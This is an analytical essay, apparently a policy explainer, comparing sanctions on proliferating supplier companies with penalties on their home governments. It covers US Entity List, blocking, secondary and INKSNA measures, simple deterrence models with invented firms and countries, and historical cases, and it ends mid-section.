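# Sanctioning companies or penalizing their home governments: what nonproliferation enforcement shows, and what it means for AI developers abroad

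## The two targets and the measures used against each

Suppose a company in state A sells missile parts to state C, and state B wants the sales to stop. State B can penalize the company, or it can penalize the government of state A, which could have refused an export license, inspected the factory or prosecuted the directors but did none of these. It can also penalize one and threaten to penalize the other. Much of nonproliferation enforcement, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, involves this choice. Most of the examples come from the United States, which has written more such penalties than any other country.

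The supplier company makes or trades the goods. Its home state is where it is based, and that state's government could license, inspect or prosecute it. A transit state is one that controlled goods pass through when they are diverted, meaning sent to a user or country they weren't licensed for. The recipient state, such as Iran or North Korea, runs the weapons program. State B is the enforcing state. The question here concerns suppliers and the governments that could stop them. Embargoes on the recipient, which try to change what Iran or North Korea wants, are a separate subject.

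One country can play several of these parts. *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 years of additions to the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties who can receive controlled US goods only under a license. For each case, the dataset includes the country of the listed party and the country whose capabilities Washington wanted to limit. The United Arab Emirates is the listed party's country in 6.0 percent of cases and the country to be limited in 0.8 percent, as one would expect of a trading hub. For Iran the pattern is reversed, at 3.7 and 15.5 percent. China is high on both, at 33.2 and 24.8 percent. These shares are approximate because the team used a language model to infer the second country from official notices. The data also do not separate home states from transit states.

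The oldest US nonproliferation sanctions laws targeted governments, cutting off foreign aid to countries engaged in specified nuclear activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010). Congress did not write explicit trade sanctions for missile proliferation until 1990, and it aimed them at the persons, American or foreign, who traded in missile parts. Broad sanctions lost favor in the mid to late 1990s, after reports that they harmed civilians.

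In CSIS's *The Story of Sanctions*, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at a Washington research center, describes the later shift to sanctioning named individuals as a move from the sledgehammer to the scalpel. These sanctions have proved less precise than their designers hoped. US lists now hold more than 18,000 names, and Reinsch notes that many banks refuse all business from a target country because they can't tell permitted transactions from forbidden ones. So a penalty on named parties can work somewhat like a penalty on a country.

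### Measures against companies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List. Under BIS regulations, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who is listed. The committee can list a party without a conviction if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the party has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy. A listed company loses access to US goods, software and technology unless BIS grants a license, but it keeps its bank accounts and can still sell to Americans.

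For some listed companies, the license requirement also covers goods that other companies make abroad with US tools or software. This broader requirement cut the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from nearly all the world's advanced chips. Huawei fell from second place among smartphone makers to ninth, according to *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), a data series from the Center for a New American Security.

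Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities*, a company can in principle be removed from the list if it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it. Lei and colleagues counted 69 removals against 3,547 additions, though that count does not show how many companies had stopped. The same regulation also allows BIS to list a company because of its government's conduct. If a host government persistently refuses to let US officials check where goods ended up, BIS may list the company that received them, even if the company did nothing to obstruct the check.

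The Entity List applies only to the names and addresses on it, so it does not cover a subsidiary under another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more. Six weeks later it suspended the new rule for a year. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Skadden, links the suspension to a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

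Blocking sanctions take more from the target. President George W. Bush created the main version for weapons suppliers in June 2005. Under *Executive Order 13382* (Federal Register, 2005), the Secretary of State identifies foreigners who have materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or who risk doing so. The Secretary of the Treasury identifies those who support them, act for them or are owned by them. The order freezes any of their property that is in the United States or held by Americans, and forbids Americans to deal with them. Targets get no advance warning, because with notice they could move their money at once.

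Most foreign trade payments pass through New York, so CNAS compares a full blocking to ejection from "the basic financial plumbing of the global economy". Blocking also extends automatically to any subsidiary in which the listed party holds 50 percent or more. The Entity List doesn't automatically cover these subsidiaries because its ownership rule is on hold.

Secondary sanctions extend to third parties that do business with the sanctioned company. Suppose a bank in state A handles the missile-parts company's payments in euros, legally under local law and with no American involved. US courts have no jurisdiction over that bank, but Washington can still tell it to choose between the company and the American market. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021) describes possible penalties for choosing the company, from the loss of export licenses or US loans up to full blocking.

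The United States first made significant use of secondary sanctions in 2010, and yearly cases rose from two in 2018 to 78 in 2020. Most of that enforcement concerned Iran's energy, oil and petrochemical trade, so it is weak evidence about missile parts. CNAS also leaves out penalties for "material support", which others often call secondary sanctions, because those penalties apply to people directly involved in illicit activity or evasion. Under that definition, the missile-parts company would normally face blocking, and secondary sanctions would threaten its banks, shippers and customers.

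The *Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (INKSNA) requires the President to report to Congress every foreign person about whom there is credible information of a relevant transfer to or from those three countries. The State Department then applies the penalties, as it did in January 2026 to firms in China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon and to two North Korean parties. The department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026) bars them from US government contracts, US assistance and purchases of American arms. It also blocks new individual licenses for controlled US exports to them and suspends existing ones. The penalties last two years. A trading firm that never sold to the US government or bought American arms has little to lose except access to those licensed exports.

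UN designation is the only one of these measures with worldwide legal force. When the Security Council or its sanctions committee names a company, every member state, including the company's home state, must freeze the company's assets. A US list imposes no such duty on the home state. The committees normally decide by consensus, so a single member that wants to protect a company can keep it off the list.

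### Measures against governments

A country measure applies to a government, or to everyone in its territory, regardless of what they have done. Traditionally, these measures restrict aid and arms sales. The Congressional Research Service lists, for instance, a ban on US military sales to any country that the President finds in material breach of its nonproliferation commitments to the United States. Other measures restrict credit. The Export-Import Bank Act, included in the same survey, can cut off US government export financing. A 1994 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Sanctions for Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), also requires American directors at international lenders to oppose any use of those lenders' funds to promote the making of a nuclear explosive. Several of these provisions are better suited to a government that is breaking its own commitments than to one that has only failed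 to police an exporter.

Export rules can also target whole countries, and the newest case concerns the chips that train and run AI models. Since November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has required a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips for a Malaysian company's data center still need a license, even if the company has never diverted any.

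BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a downgraded status in the US export control system. In the same sentence, it threatened to put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. US rules sort countries into groups, and a country moved to a less trusted group generally faces more license requirements and fewer exceptions. Tariffs are one way to restrict a country's access to the American market.

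| Measure | Falls on | Who imposes it | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Named company, person or address | Commerce, on an interagency committee's decision | US goods, software and technology without a license |
| Blocking sanctions (Executive Order 13382) | Named company or person, and majority-owned subsidiaries | State and Treasury | Assets in American hands, all dealings with Americans, most dollar payments |
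| Secondary sanctions | Foreign company or bank whose dealings have no US link | State or Treasury | Anything from export licenses or US loans to full blocking |
| INKSNA | Named company or person | State | US contracts, assistance, arms and export licenses, for two years |
| UN designation | Named company or person | Security Council or its committee | Access to its assets in all member states |
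| Aid or arms cutoff | Government | President, under acts of Congress | Aid money, American weapons |
| Loan denial | Government and borrowers in the country | Export-Import Bank, US directors at international lenders | Export credit, US support for loans |
| Country-wide license requirement | Nearly every buyer in the country | Commerce | License-free access to the goods in question |
| Downgraded export status | Every buyer in the country | Commerce | Lighter license rules and exceptions |
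| Tariffs or import restrictions | Every exporter in the country | President or Congress | Sales or profit in the US market |

### How the law divides company from government

US officials often state which target they have chosen. When the State Department penalized 30 parties in ten countries under INKSNA in March 2017, it said the sanctions "do not apply" to those parties' countries or governments (full statement in The Iran Primer, 2017). The pattern extends beyond INKSNA. CNAS counted 258 blocking designations of Chinese parties since 2000 under programs aimed at something other than China, such as Iran or nuclear proliferation, and 67 under programs aimed at China.

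The distinction between penalizing a company and penalizing its government is less clear than the announcement suggests. The State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2015) applied the same INKSNA penalties to Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, and to the Syrian Air Force. A penalty on an air force seems to penalize the government that commands it, and some missile sanctions law expressly extends a penalty from a state body to the state.

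Other statutes give the home government a deadline to act before the penalty on the company takes effect. Under the 1994 nuclear law, once the President finds that a foreign company knowingly and materially helped a bomb program, Congress urges immediate talks with the government that has jurisdiction over it. The President may delay the penalty, a ban on US government purchases from the company, for up to 90 days during the talks. If the home government takes "specific and effective actions, including appropriate penalties" to end the company's involvement, the ban does not take effect. If the home government is still acting, the President may delay the ban for another 90 days.

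The missile sanctions of 1990 have a similar exception, available only to companies whose home governments follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to restrict missile exports. Washington can lift the penalty on such a company once its government has dealt with the violation through its courts or other enforcement. Whether the company remains under sanctions can therefore depend on what its home government does.

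Home states already have a duty to act, regardless of what the United States does. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds all states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. States must not support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and must pass and enforce laws against such activity. They must also keep domestic controls over related materials, which Chatham House, the London policy institute, says include physical protection, border policing, and export and transshipment controls with criminal or civil penalties.

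Those penalties apply to the exporter, and the resolution provides none for a government that passes no law or ignores the one it passes. It set up a committee to report to the Council on how states carry out their duties. An enforcing state can therefore cite a legal obligation when it complains to state A, but it has to impose any punishment itself.

### What counts as success

Sanctions serve at least four aims, and a measure can achieve one while failing at the rest. Deterrence works when companies that have not yet sold anything see the penalty and turn down the order. Constraint works when the weapons program gets its parts later, at a higher price or in worse quality, even if no one has changed their mind. Coercion works when the penalized party changes its conduct to get relief. Signaling shows banks, allies and voters which trade the enforcing state will not accept.

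Reinsch applies this kind of distinction to Russia, judging that the sanctions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine have so far failed if the goal was to change Russian behavior, but have worked if it was to complicate the war effort and weaken the economy. Officials who sanction missile suppliers tend to claim the more modest kind of goal. According to Crisis Group, when the State Department penalized four entities in China and Russia, it said it was working to "impede" Iran's missile development and "spotlight" its foreign suppliers. Those are goals of constraint and signaling, and the department did not promise that the suppliers would reform.

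The measures differ in which aims they can serve. Blocking sanctions can constrain a company from the first day, even if it never changes its behavior. INKSNA penalties can hardly constrain a firm with no American business, though they may serve as a warning to its bank. An aid cutoff doesn't remove any missile parts from the market, so it stops the trade only if the government gives in and then acts against the exporter. A country-wide license requirement constrains directly and may also coerce, but it burdens buyers who did nothing wrong.

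"Changed behavior" is just as ambiguous, because the company, the home government and the total flow of goods can each change without the others. Suppose state B blacklists a company in state A, and the company never sells to state C again. If C buys the same part from a competitor, C's program has lost perhaps a few weeks. If B instead threatens to cut aid to A, and A passes an export control law, the government has changed, but the company may keep selling if nobody inspects it, or move its sales to a transit state. The flow can also stop without any change in A, because C has learned to make the part itself.

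Each also needs its own evidence. For a home government, the evidence is its laws, license refusals and prosecutions. For the flow of goods, it is seizures, customs data and missile debris, all of which are partial, and a drop in seizures may mean less smuggling or less thorough customs inspections. Evidence about a single company is also ambiguous, though it looks easiest to collect, because a listed company that disappears from the trade records may have quit the business or reopened under another name.

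## The case for sanctioning the company

Much of the case for company measures comes from the US officials who used them against Iran. Stuart Levey (2009), then the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, told the Senate that the department's strategy since 2006 had been to act against specific banks, companies, people and government bodies, using Executive Order 13382 and a similar order on terrorism. Many of those targets were from Iran, the recipient state, and were not foreign suppliers. Most of the reasoning also applies to suppliers, but with weaker evidence.

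### Blame and evidence

One reason to sanction the company is fairness, since the company made the sale and most of the people who would be hurt by a tariff or an aid cutoff had nothing to do with it. Matthew Levitt, a former Treasury official, wrote that targeted financial measures are "aimed at illicit conduct not at a specific country". In the speech *Preserving the Power of US Economic Statecraft* (2019), Jacob Lew, who was Treasury Secretary under President Obama, recalled embargoes that hurt bystanders as much as targets and lasted for decades without changing policy. He also worried that harm to bystanders makes friendly countries less willing to cooperate. *Getting the Balance Right*, by the scholars Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2021), likewise recommends targeted sanctions that spare innocent people, preferably imposed by many countries together.

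Sanctioning a company also requires less proof than penalizing its government. An invoice, a bank transfer and a shipping record can show that a company sold a missile part, but not whether its government approved the sale, ignored it or never knew. Without knowing which, it is hard to justify punishing the government.

Specific evidence can also win over other countries. David Cohen (2011), who succeeded Levey at the Treasury, testified that exposing Iranian entities' deceptive conduct had built support among foreign governments for similar action. But much of the evidence stays secret. Rosenberg and Tama (2019), in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal*, argue that this secrecy often leads companies to misunderstand US policy, and that publishing the basis for listings would make it clearer to potential violators what to avoid.

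### Banks and suppliers drop the company

US law binds Americans, but a listing often has effects well beyond them. Levey described the process in testimony reproduced by Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programs. When some banks and businesses cut off a risky customer, those that keep the customer face more damage to their reputations, so more of them cut it off too. Once most of the private sector has done so, governments find it easier to make the restrictions compulsory.

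Banks have an especially strong reason to leave. A foreign bank normally needs an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account, to make dollar payments. Under laws passed in 2010 and 2011, foreign banks could lose those accounts if they handled certain Iranian business, as Cohen (2013) explained to Congress. The Atlantic Council (2019) found that even the threat of secondary sanctions leads many non-US companies to change their behavior.

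The Treasury has used single cases as warnings. In 2017 it cut the Bank of Dandong, a Chinese bank, off from the US financial system after finding that it had laundered money for a Chinese trading conglomerate working for North Korea. A Treasury official told Congress that other banks handling North Korean payments "should take heed". Forrer (2018) writes in *Secondary Economic Sanctions*, an Atlantic Council brief, that the point was to deter larger Chinese banks.

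Most of these accounts come from officials defending their own program, and Forrer warns that governments have an interest in claiming that their sanctions worked. The ripple effect is plausible because banks care about dollar access, but the testimony does not show how many suppliers lost their banks or what happened to their sales afterward.

### The home government can stay out of it

Washington can penalize a company and keep negotiating with its government about other things. The Obama administration did this with China, according to *The Use and Misuse of Economic Statecraft* (Lew and Nephew 2018, *Foreign Affairs*). The administration imposed secondary sanctions on many Chinese entities for doing business with Iran but spared the Chinese buyers of Iranian oil, even though China had cut its purchases by less than the 20 percent that other countries managed. Washington accepted the smaller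 cut because a fight over oil could have damaged other negotiations or started a trade war.

Sanctioning a company can still cause a dispute with its home government. In 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas nearly $9 billion for violating sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Sudan. The French government accused the United States of "economic warfare", and President François Hollande tried to get the fine waived. Forrer thinks a few penalties on minor firms will probably neither provoke a government nor change its mind. Penalties large enough to change its mind may also make it retaliate. This tradeoff may be acceptable to someone who wants only to stop a particular supplier, because that doesn't require changing the home government's mind.

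Sanctioning the company also doesn't require a competent home government. A state with no working export control office can't police its exporters even if it stands to lose aid, and a government that has never heard of a trading firm can't have chosen to protect it. Forrer cites a report that found 49 countries trading with or investing in North Korea in breach of UN sanctions. Washington could hardly penalize 49 governments at once, but it could sanction the companies it identified in each country. Forrer argues, however, that with enforcement this lax, secondary sanctions would probably have little effect on North Korea.

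### When a listing deters a sale

The deterrence argument can be put as a condition. Let *p* be the probability that a sale leads to a listing, *L* the loss the company would suffer if listed, and *G* its profit on the sale. A company that cares only about money refuses the sale when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Two hypothetical companies, Alder Instruments and Birch Trading, can each earn $2 million by selling gyroscopes to a missile program, and each faces a 10 percent chance that the U.S. government will find out and impose blocking sanctions.

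Alder has large sales in the United States, and a listing would cost it $100 million in future profits. Its expected loss is $10 million, five times what it would earn from the order, so it refuses. Birch has no American customers and takes payment in local currency. A listing would cost it perhaps $1 million to replace a few nervous suppliers. Its expected loss is $100,000, so it takes the order.

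Better intelligence would not change Birch's decision. Alder refuses if its chance of being listed is above 2 percent, but Birch would come out $1 million ahead even if it were certain to be listed. Only a bigger loss could deter Birch, and for a company like this the loss has to come through its bank. Suppose the bank depends on dollar payments and would close Birch's accounts if the company were listed, costing it $30 million in other business. Birch's expected loss is then $3 million, and it refuses. If the bank has no American business either, Birch still sells.

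The enforcing state can also try to raise *p*, or at least the company's estimate of it. Rosenberg and Tama recommend penalizing small and large firms in many industries, inside and outside the United States, so that companies of every kind feel at risk. The home government can offset this by lowering *L*, for example with contracts or loans for the listed company.

The condition describes a company that isn't yet listed. Once Alder is listed, it has already taken most of the loss, so another sale risks little more unless good conduct could get it removed. Washington has penalized some suppliers several times, including the Chinese arms maker NORINCO. Rosenberg and Tama want officials to give every listed party a credible way off the list. They point out that the Treasury removed only 52 names from its sanctions lists in 2018, compared with 388 in 2017 and 450 in 2014. Those figures cover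 every kind of sanctions target, so they don't show how many weapons suppliers were removed.

Deterrence is also hard to see in the record. If Alder turns the order down, Washington may never learn that anyone offered it. The companies on a sanctions list are mostly the ones that were not deterred, so their later behavior doesn't show how many others were.

### What broad studies found

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, tried to measure targeted sanctions more systematically. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) covers every targeted sanction the UN imposed in those years. The researchers divided 23 country regimes into 63 episodes to track changes in the measures and their purposes. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* describes an earlier version with 56 episodes and more than 280 variables for each. The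 researchers rated coercion, constraint and signaling separately.

Overall, they judged the sanctions effective 22 percent of the time. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work*, report that sanctions were effective 27 percent of the time when meant to constrain or signal, but only 10 percent when meant to coerce. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013), Sue Eckert said people see targeted sanctions as largely ineffective because they look for policy change, but that sanctions more often achieve the broader purposes "to constrain or to signal something symbolic."

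This helps the case for company measures somewhat, since officials who list missile suppliers mostly claim to be constraining a program. But 27 percent is not a high rate, and it isn't the chance that a listed supplier will stop, because the study rated episodes in a country's sanctions rather than individual companies. An episode could count as effective because a rebel group had trouble buying weapons. UN sanctions also bind every member state, unlike a US listing.

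Biersteker and van Bergeijk also use an older database from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, with almost 200 cases of sanctions of all kinds. About a third succeeded. Where trade with the sanctioning country had been worth more than 10 percent of the target's economy, almost half did. Targets with more to lose gave in more often, as the deterrence condition would predict if countries behave at all like companies. Biersteker and van Bergeijk add that threats work better than imposed sanctions, provided the target believes the threats.

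Forrer describes an "overwhelming consensus" among researchers that secondary sanctions don't work, partly because the losses they cause are rarely large enough to change a country's policy. That is a serious objection if the aim is to change policy in Beijing or Tehran, but less so if the aim is to make one bank close one account.

### Why companies left Iran

Supporters of secondary sanctions often cite Iran between 2010 and 2014. Foreign companies wound down their investments in Iranian energy and stopped payments involving blacklisted Iranian banks, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program. David Mortlock, in a 2017 passage that Forrer quotes, says the companies obeyed because they feared losing the US market and because their own governments accepted the American threats and "gave their companies no cover". Lew and Nephew put more weight on the fear, writing that foreign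 banks and companies often comply because they want to keep their access to the American market and the dollar, "not because their own governments require it".

Two earlier disputes suggest that a home government's backing for its companies can matter. Lee's *Provocative, but Effective*, a Dartmouth student's comparison of three cases, discusses both. In 1982 European companies were helping the Soviet Union build a gas pipeline. Washington barred them from supplying equipment made with American parts or under American licenses. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to honor the contracts, and several kept shipping. After nearly five months of deadlock the United States gave up.

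Sales figures, though not a measure of profit, also suggest that some of the companies had more to lose by obeying. West German pipeline contracts were worth $840 million, compared with $556 million in sales of related goods to the United States. For France, the figures were $615 million and $184 million.

In 1996, when Congress passed a law threatening foreign companies that did business in Cuba, the European Union forbade its companies to comply. President Clinton suspended part of the law, and the Europeans concluded that they could defy it with few consequences. Even so, the Austrian bank Bawag decided to follow the US rules, and the Austrian government threatened it with legal action.

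The Iran sanctions of 2010 don't show which of the two explanations is right, because European governments were also worried about Iran's nuclear program and soon banned much of the same business themselves. President Trump's 2018 decision to leave the nuclear agreement and reimpose the sanctions is a better test, because European governments opposed it and began looking for ways to pay Iran outside the dollar system. Major companies still left Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020).

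*Meeting the challenge of secondary sanctions*, a paper from the European policy institute ECFR, notes that it is hard to find a European business with no direct or indirect exposure to the US market. The EU again had a law that barred companies from complying with the US sanctions, but lawyers writing in The National Law Review thought its penalties were minor for many multinational companies compared with losing all their American business, which "could be a death sentence".

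So Mortlock's second reason doesn't seem necessary. When the threatened loss is large enough, companies obey Washington even if their governments would rather they didn't. But the companies in these cases were mostly oil firms, banks and other multinationals, which resemble Alder. Their departure is weak evidence of how a small trader in missile parts would respond. Millar and colleagues describe how North Korea, for instance, has withstood heavy sanctions with the help of lax Chinese enforcement and a network of front companies.

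Lew and Nephew also worry that the threat will weaken. If the United States keeps using secondary sanctions without international support, they expect other countries to shift away from the American economy and financial system over 20 to 30 years. Some companies may escape the threat sooner, because Lew and Nephew expect them to put their American business and their sanctioned business in separate firms. Alder could then sell its gyroscopes through a firm with no American customers, and would risk about as much as Birch does.

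## The case for penalizing the government, or for holding that penalty in reserve

If Alder moves its gyroscope business into a separate firm, Washington has to list that firm as well, which it can do only if U.S. intelligence finds it. Alder's home government can deal with both firms at once, because its licensing rules, inspectors and prosecutors can reach every company in its territory.

Listing one company also does little good if another can fill the order. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering 2025), a staff report for a commission that advises Congress, cites an example from the research organization RAND. The head of a North Korean military procurement company managed 20 component suppliers in mainland China and Hong Kong over a decade. The procurement company could still do business in China after UN authorities discovered it.

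Sales to Russia raise the same problem on a larger scale. Between February 2022 and August 2025, the Commerce Department put 125 parties in China and Hong Kong on the Entity List for supporting Russia's military. Ayres and Tsering still describe China as the largest supplier of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that sustain Russia's war in Ukraine. The listings did not end this trade, most of which serves a conventional war, though nobody knows how much larger it would have been without them.

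### Tolerance as a policy choice

A government that knowingly allows the trade has made a choice, and sanctions on the companies do little to penalize it for that choice. It loses some tax revenue at most, and it keeps whatever goodwill the sales have earned it in the recipient state.

That goodwill can be worth more than the sales. Ayres and Tsering think the benefits to Beijing of helping Iran, Russia and North Korea evade sanctions include cheap oil and gas, a United States too busy elsewhere to concentrate on Asia, and practice in making payments outside the American financial system. Sanctioning a trading firm does not remove these benefits.

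Governments may also tolerate some kinds of trade but not others. China says it opposes an Iranian bomb, and according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Iran Fact Sheet* (2026), public reporting from the past two decades does not indicate that China directly helped Iran's nuclear weapons program. Most allegations concern dual-use technology, missile-related materials and sanctions evasion. This suggests that Beijing can stop the exports it most wants to stop, although dual-use goods are harder to police because most sales are legitimate.

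### When a home government polices its companies

The argument can be put as a condition, much like the one for companies. Let *q* be the probability that the enforcing state will penalize the government if it does not police its exporters, and *S* the loss it would suffer. Let *C* be the cost of policing and *V* the value the government places on the trade, including taxes, jobs, bribes and influence with the recipient state. The government polices when

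*q* × *S* > *C* + *V*

and only if it is able to. If the government would rather the trade stopped, *V* is negative.

Take two invented countries, Arden and Belmark, whose companies both sell missile parts.

Arden is willing to police the trade but lacks the means. It is within range of the missiles and would pay $5 million a year to be rid of the trade, so *V* is minus $5 million. Policing would cost $4 million a year. The right side of the condition is therefore minus $1 million, so Arden would police even if nobody threatened it with a penalty. But it has no export control law, and its customs officers can't tell a missile gyroscope from one made for a civilian aircraft.

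Suppose Washington now threatens to cut $100 million in aid, and Arden puts the chance of a cut at 20 percent. Arden's expected loss rises from zero to $20 million, but its customs officers still can't recognize a gyroscope. If Washington carries out the threat, Arden may have to dismiss some of those officers. Giving Arden training, testing equipment and the names of the companies would do more good.

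Weak enforcement is partly a government's choice. A government can leave its customs service underfunded for years because it has faced no penalty for the results. The threat of one might get it to start building an export control office, but the deadline would have to allow enough time to build it.

Belmark's government could police the missile trade but is unwilling to. It has a licensing office and good inspectors, and enforcement would cost it only $10 million a year. But it values the trade at $150 million, mostly because the recipient state is a useful partner against a common rival. If Washington sanctions only Belmark's companies, the government's own expected penalty is close to zero, so it does nothing.

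Washington then threatens a tariff that would cost Belmark $1 billion. Belmark thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Washington means it, so its expected loss is $100 million, less than the $160 million it would give up by policing. Belmark would police if it put the chance above 16 percent. At 20 percent, for example, its expected loss would be $200 million. Doubling the tariff at the same probability would also raise the expected loss to $200 million, but a bigger tariff usually costs the enforcing state more too, so Belmark may find the threat harder to believe.

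### What the study of bomb programs found

The condition implies that threats should work best on governments that depend heavily on the enforcing state, since they have the most to lose. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller tested a similar idea on governments that might want nuclear weapons. He combined a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of US nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

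Dependence here means economic and security ties to the United States, such as trade, aid and American troops stationed in the country. Miller argues that the threat to cut these ties became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress wrote penalties into law and Washington began to impose them regularly. From then on, leaders of dependent states could expect severe penalties for a bomb program, so if he is right, fewer of them should have started one.

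The historical pattern fits this argument. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of his research, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States.

Sanctions did much worse against programs that were already running. They succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent, according to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's review of Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (in Saunders, Coe and colleagues, *Roundtable XI-9*, 2019). Miller argues that most states with a lot to lose had already been deterred, so Washington was imposing sanctions on those with little to lose. As with listed companies, the failure rate doesn't measure how many others were deterred.

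Taiwan and South Korea were exceptions. Both depended on the United States, but they started their programs before Congress passed the laws, when they had little reason to expect a penalty. Both gave up their programs under American pressure. A home government that began tolerating missile sales when nobody objected might likewise stop tolerating them once it saw that the threat was real.

It is hard to credit American threats with the whole decline, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s. Miller did control for treaty ratification, and he found that ratification and dependence each reduced the odds of a weapons program. The effect may also be fading. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that US nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective.

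The bigger limitation here is that Miller studied states seeking weapons, not states whose companies supply them. A government has much less at stake in tolerating a few exporters than in building a bomb, so it may give in to less pressure. Tolerating exporters is also easier to deny, which lowers the chance of a penalty.

In the same roundtable, the historian Jayita Sarkar argues that American policy in the 1970s looks much less effective once one includes the supplier states, because European governments and their firms were determined to export nuclear technology. Miller replies that Washington eventually brought these exports under control. Before 1980, European allies exported equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. He finds no clear case of a European state sponsoring such a transfer after 1980.

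That is encouraging evidence that dependent supplier governments can change their export policy. It is weaker evidence about whether they police their companies, because a count of state-sponsored transfers leaves out private sales that a government failed to stop. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was also new at the time, so the change may have come partly from agreement among the suppliers as well as from American pressure.

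### List the company, then press the government

The enforcing state can combine the two approaches by listing the company at once and giving the home government its evidence and a deadline to act. It then penalizes the government only if the government fails to act by the deadline. The 1994 nuclear law almost reverses this order by letting the President hold back the penalty on the company while the home government responds.

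Listing the company first lets Washington start to constrain it without waiting for a foreign government to act. That government then has the company's invoices and shipping records, so if it still does nothing, it can no longer say that it had never heard of the company.

The deadline also helps to tell Arden from Belmark, which look much alike from abroad because missile parts leave both countries. Once Arden has the file, it is likely to ask for help, and it can at least question the directors or close the firm's warehouse. Belmark can do much more, so if it does nothing, that is probably its choice. But Belmark could raid one firm for show and leave the others alone, so the demand has to name actions that outsiders can check, such as charges against the directors or a license requirement for the part in question.

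A sanctioning state has reasons to talk to the home government before listing anyone. A listing warns the company, which may destroy its records or move its stock before the police arrive. The listing may also embarrass officials who would have cooperated quietly. Given a few weeks of private warning, a government like Arden's could make a seizure, but Belmark's might pass the warning straight to the company. Sharing the evidence can also expose the informant or intercepted message it came from.

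Broader studies of sanctions give similar advice. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, reviewed 20 cases of American economic pressure on other countries and recommends running such efforts as campaigns, setting the conditions for success and failure in advance and adjusting the pressure as the target responds. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, find that sanctions too often stay in place because nobody planned for their end, and they want governments to plan from the start how they might escalate sanctions and how they would lift them.

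### A credible threat and a clear way out

Belmark will not police its companies if it doubts that the penalty will come, and it has good reason to doubt this because past defiance has gone unpunished. It must also believe that policing them will spare it the penalty. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller calls this second requirement crucial but often overlooked.

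The condition above assumed that a government that polices is safe. Let *r* be the probability that the enforcing state penalizes it anyway. The condition then becomes

(*q* − *r*) × *S* > *C* + *V*

Suppose Belmark expects a 20 percent chance of the tariff if it does nothing, and still a 10 percent chance if it polices the trade, because Washington is also angry about its steel exports. Although the threat is as credible as before, policing now saves Belmark only an expected $100 million and still costs $160 million, so Belmark lets the trade continue.

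Miller thinks the United States has badly damaged the credibility of its assurances. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under heavy sanctions. Iran was still complying with the nuclear agreement when Washington reimposed sanctions in 2018. Neither was a supplier government under pressure to police its exporters, but such a government could reasonably wonder whether it would be treated any better. Miller recommends offering prompt and meaningful sanctions relief and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with the same country.

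Tariffs make this harder because governments use them for many purposes. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced a 25 percent tariff on imports from any country that bought Venezuelan oil. Sabatini and Isard ask whether a country could have bargained the tariff away by opening its market to American goods. If so, a government might keep buying the oil and offer to import more American soybeans instead. A government that couldn't tell what Washington wanted most might offer nothing.

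### The cost to bystanders and to diplomacy

The main objection to penalizing countries is that it harms bystanders. In August 2025 the Trump administration put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, and the tariff fell on exporters who had bought none of it. According to Ayres and Tsering, large refiners in China then took the opportunity to lock in more Russian oil. That case concerned buyers of oil, but a weapons program might likewise replace one supplier country with another.

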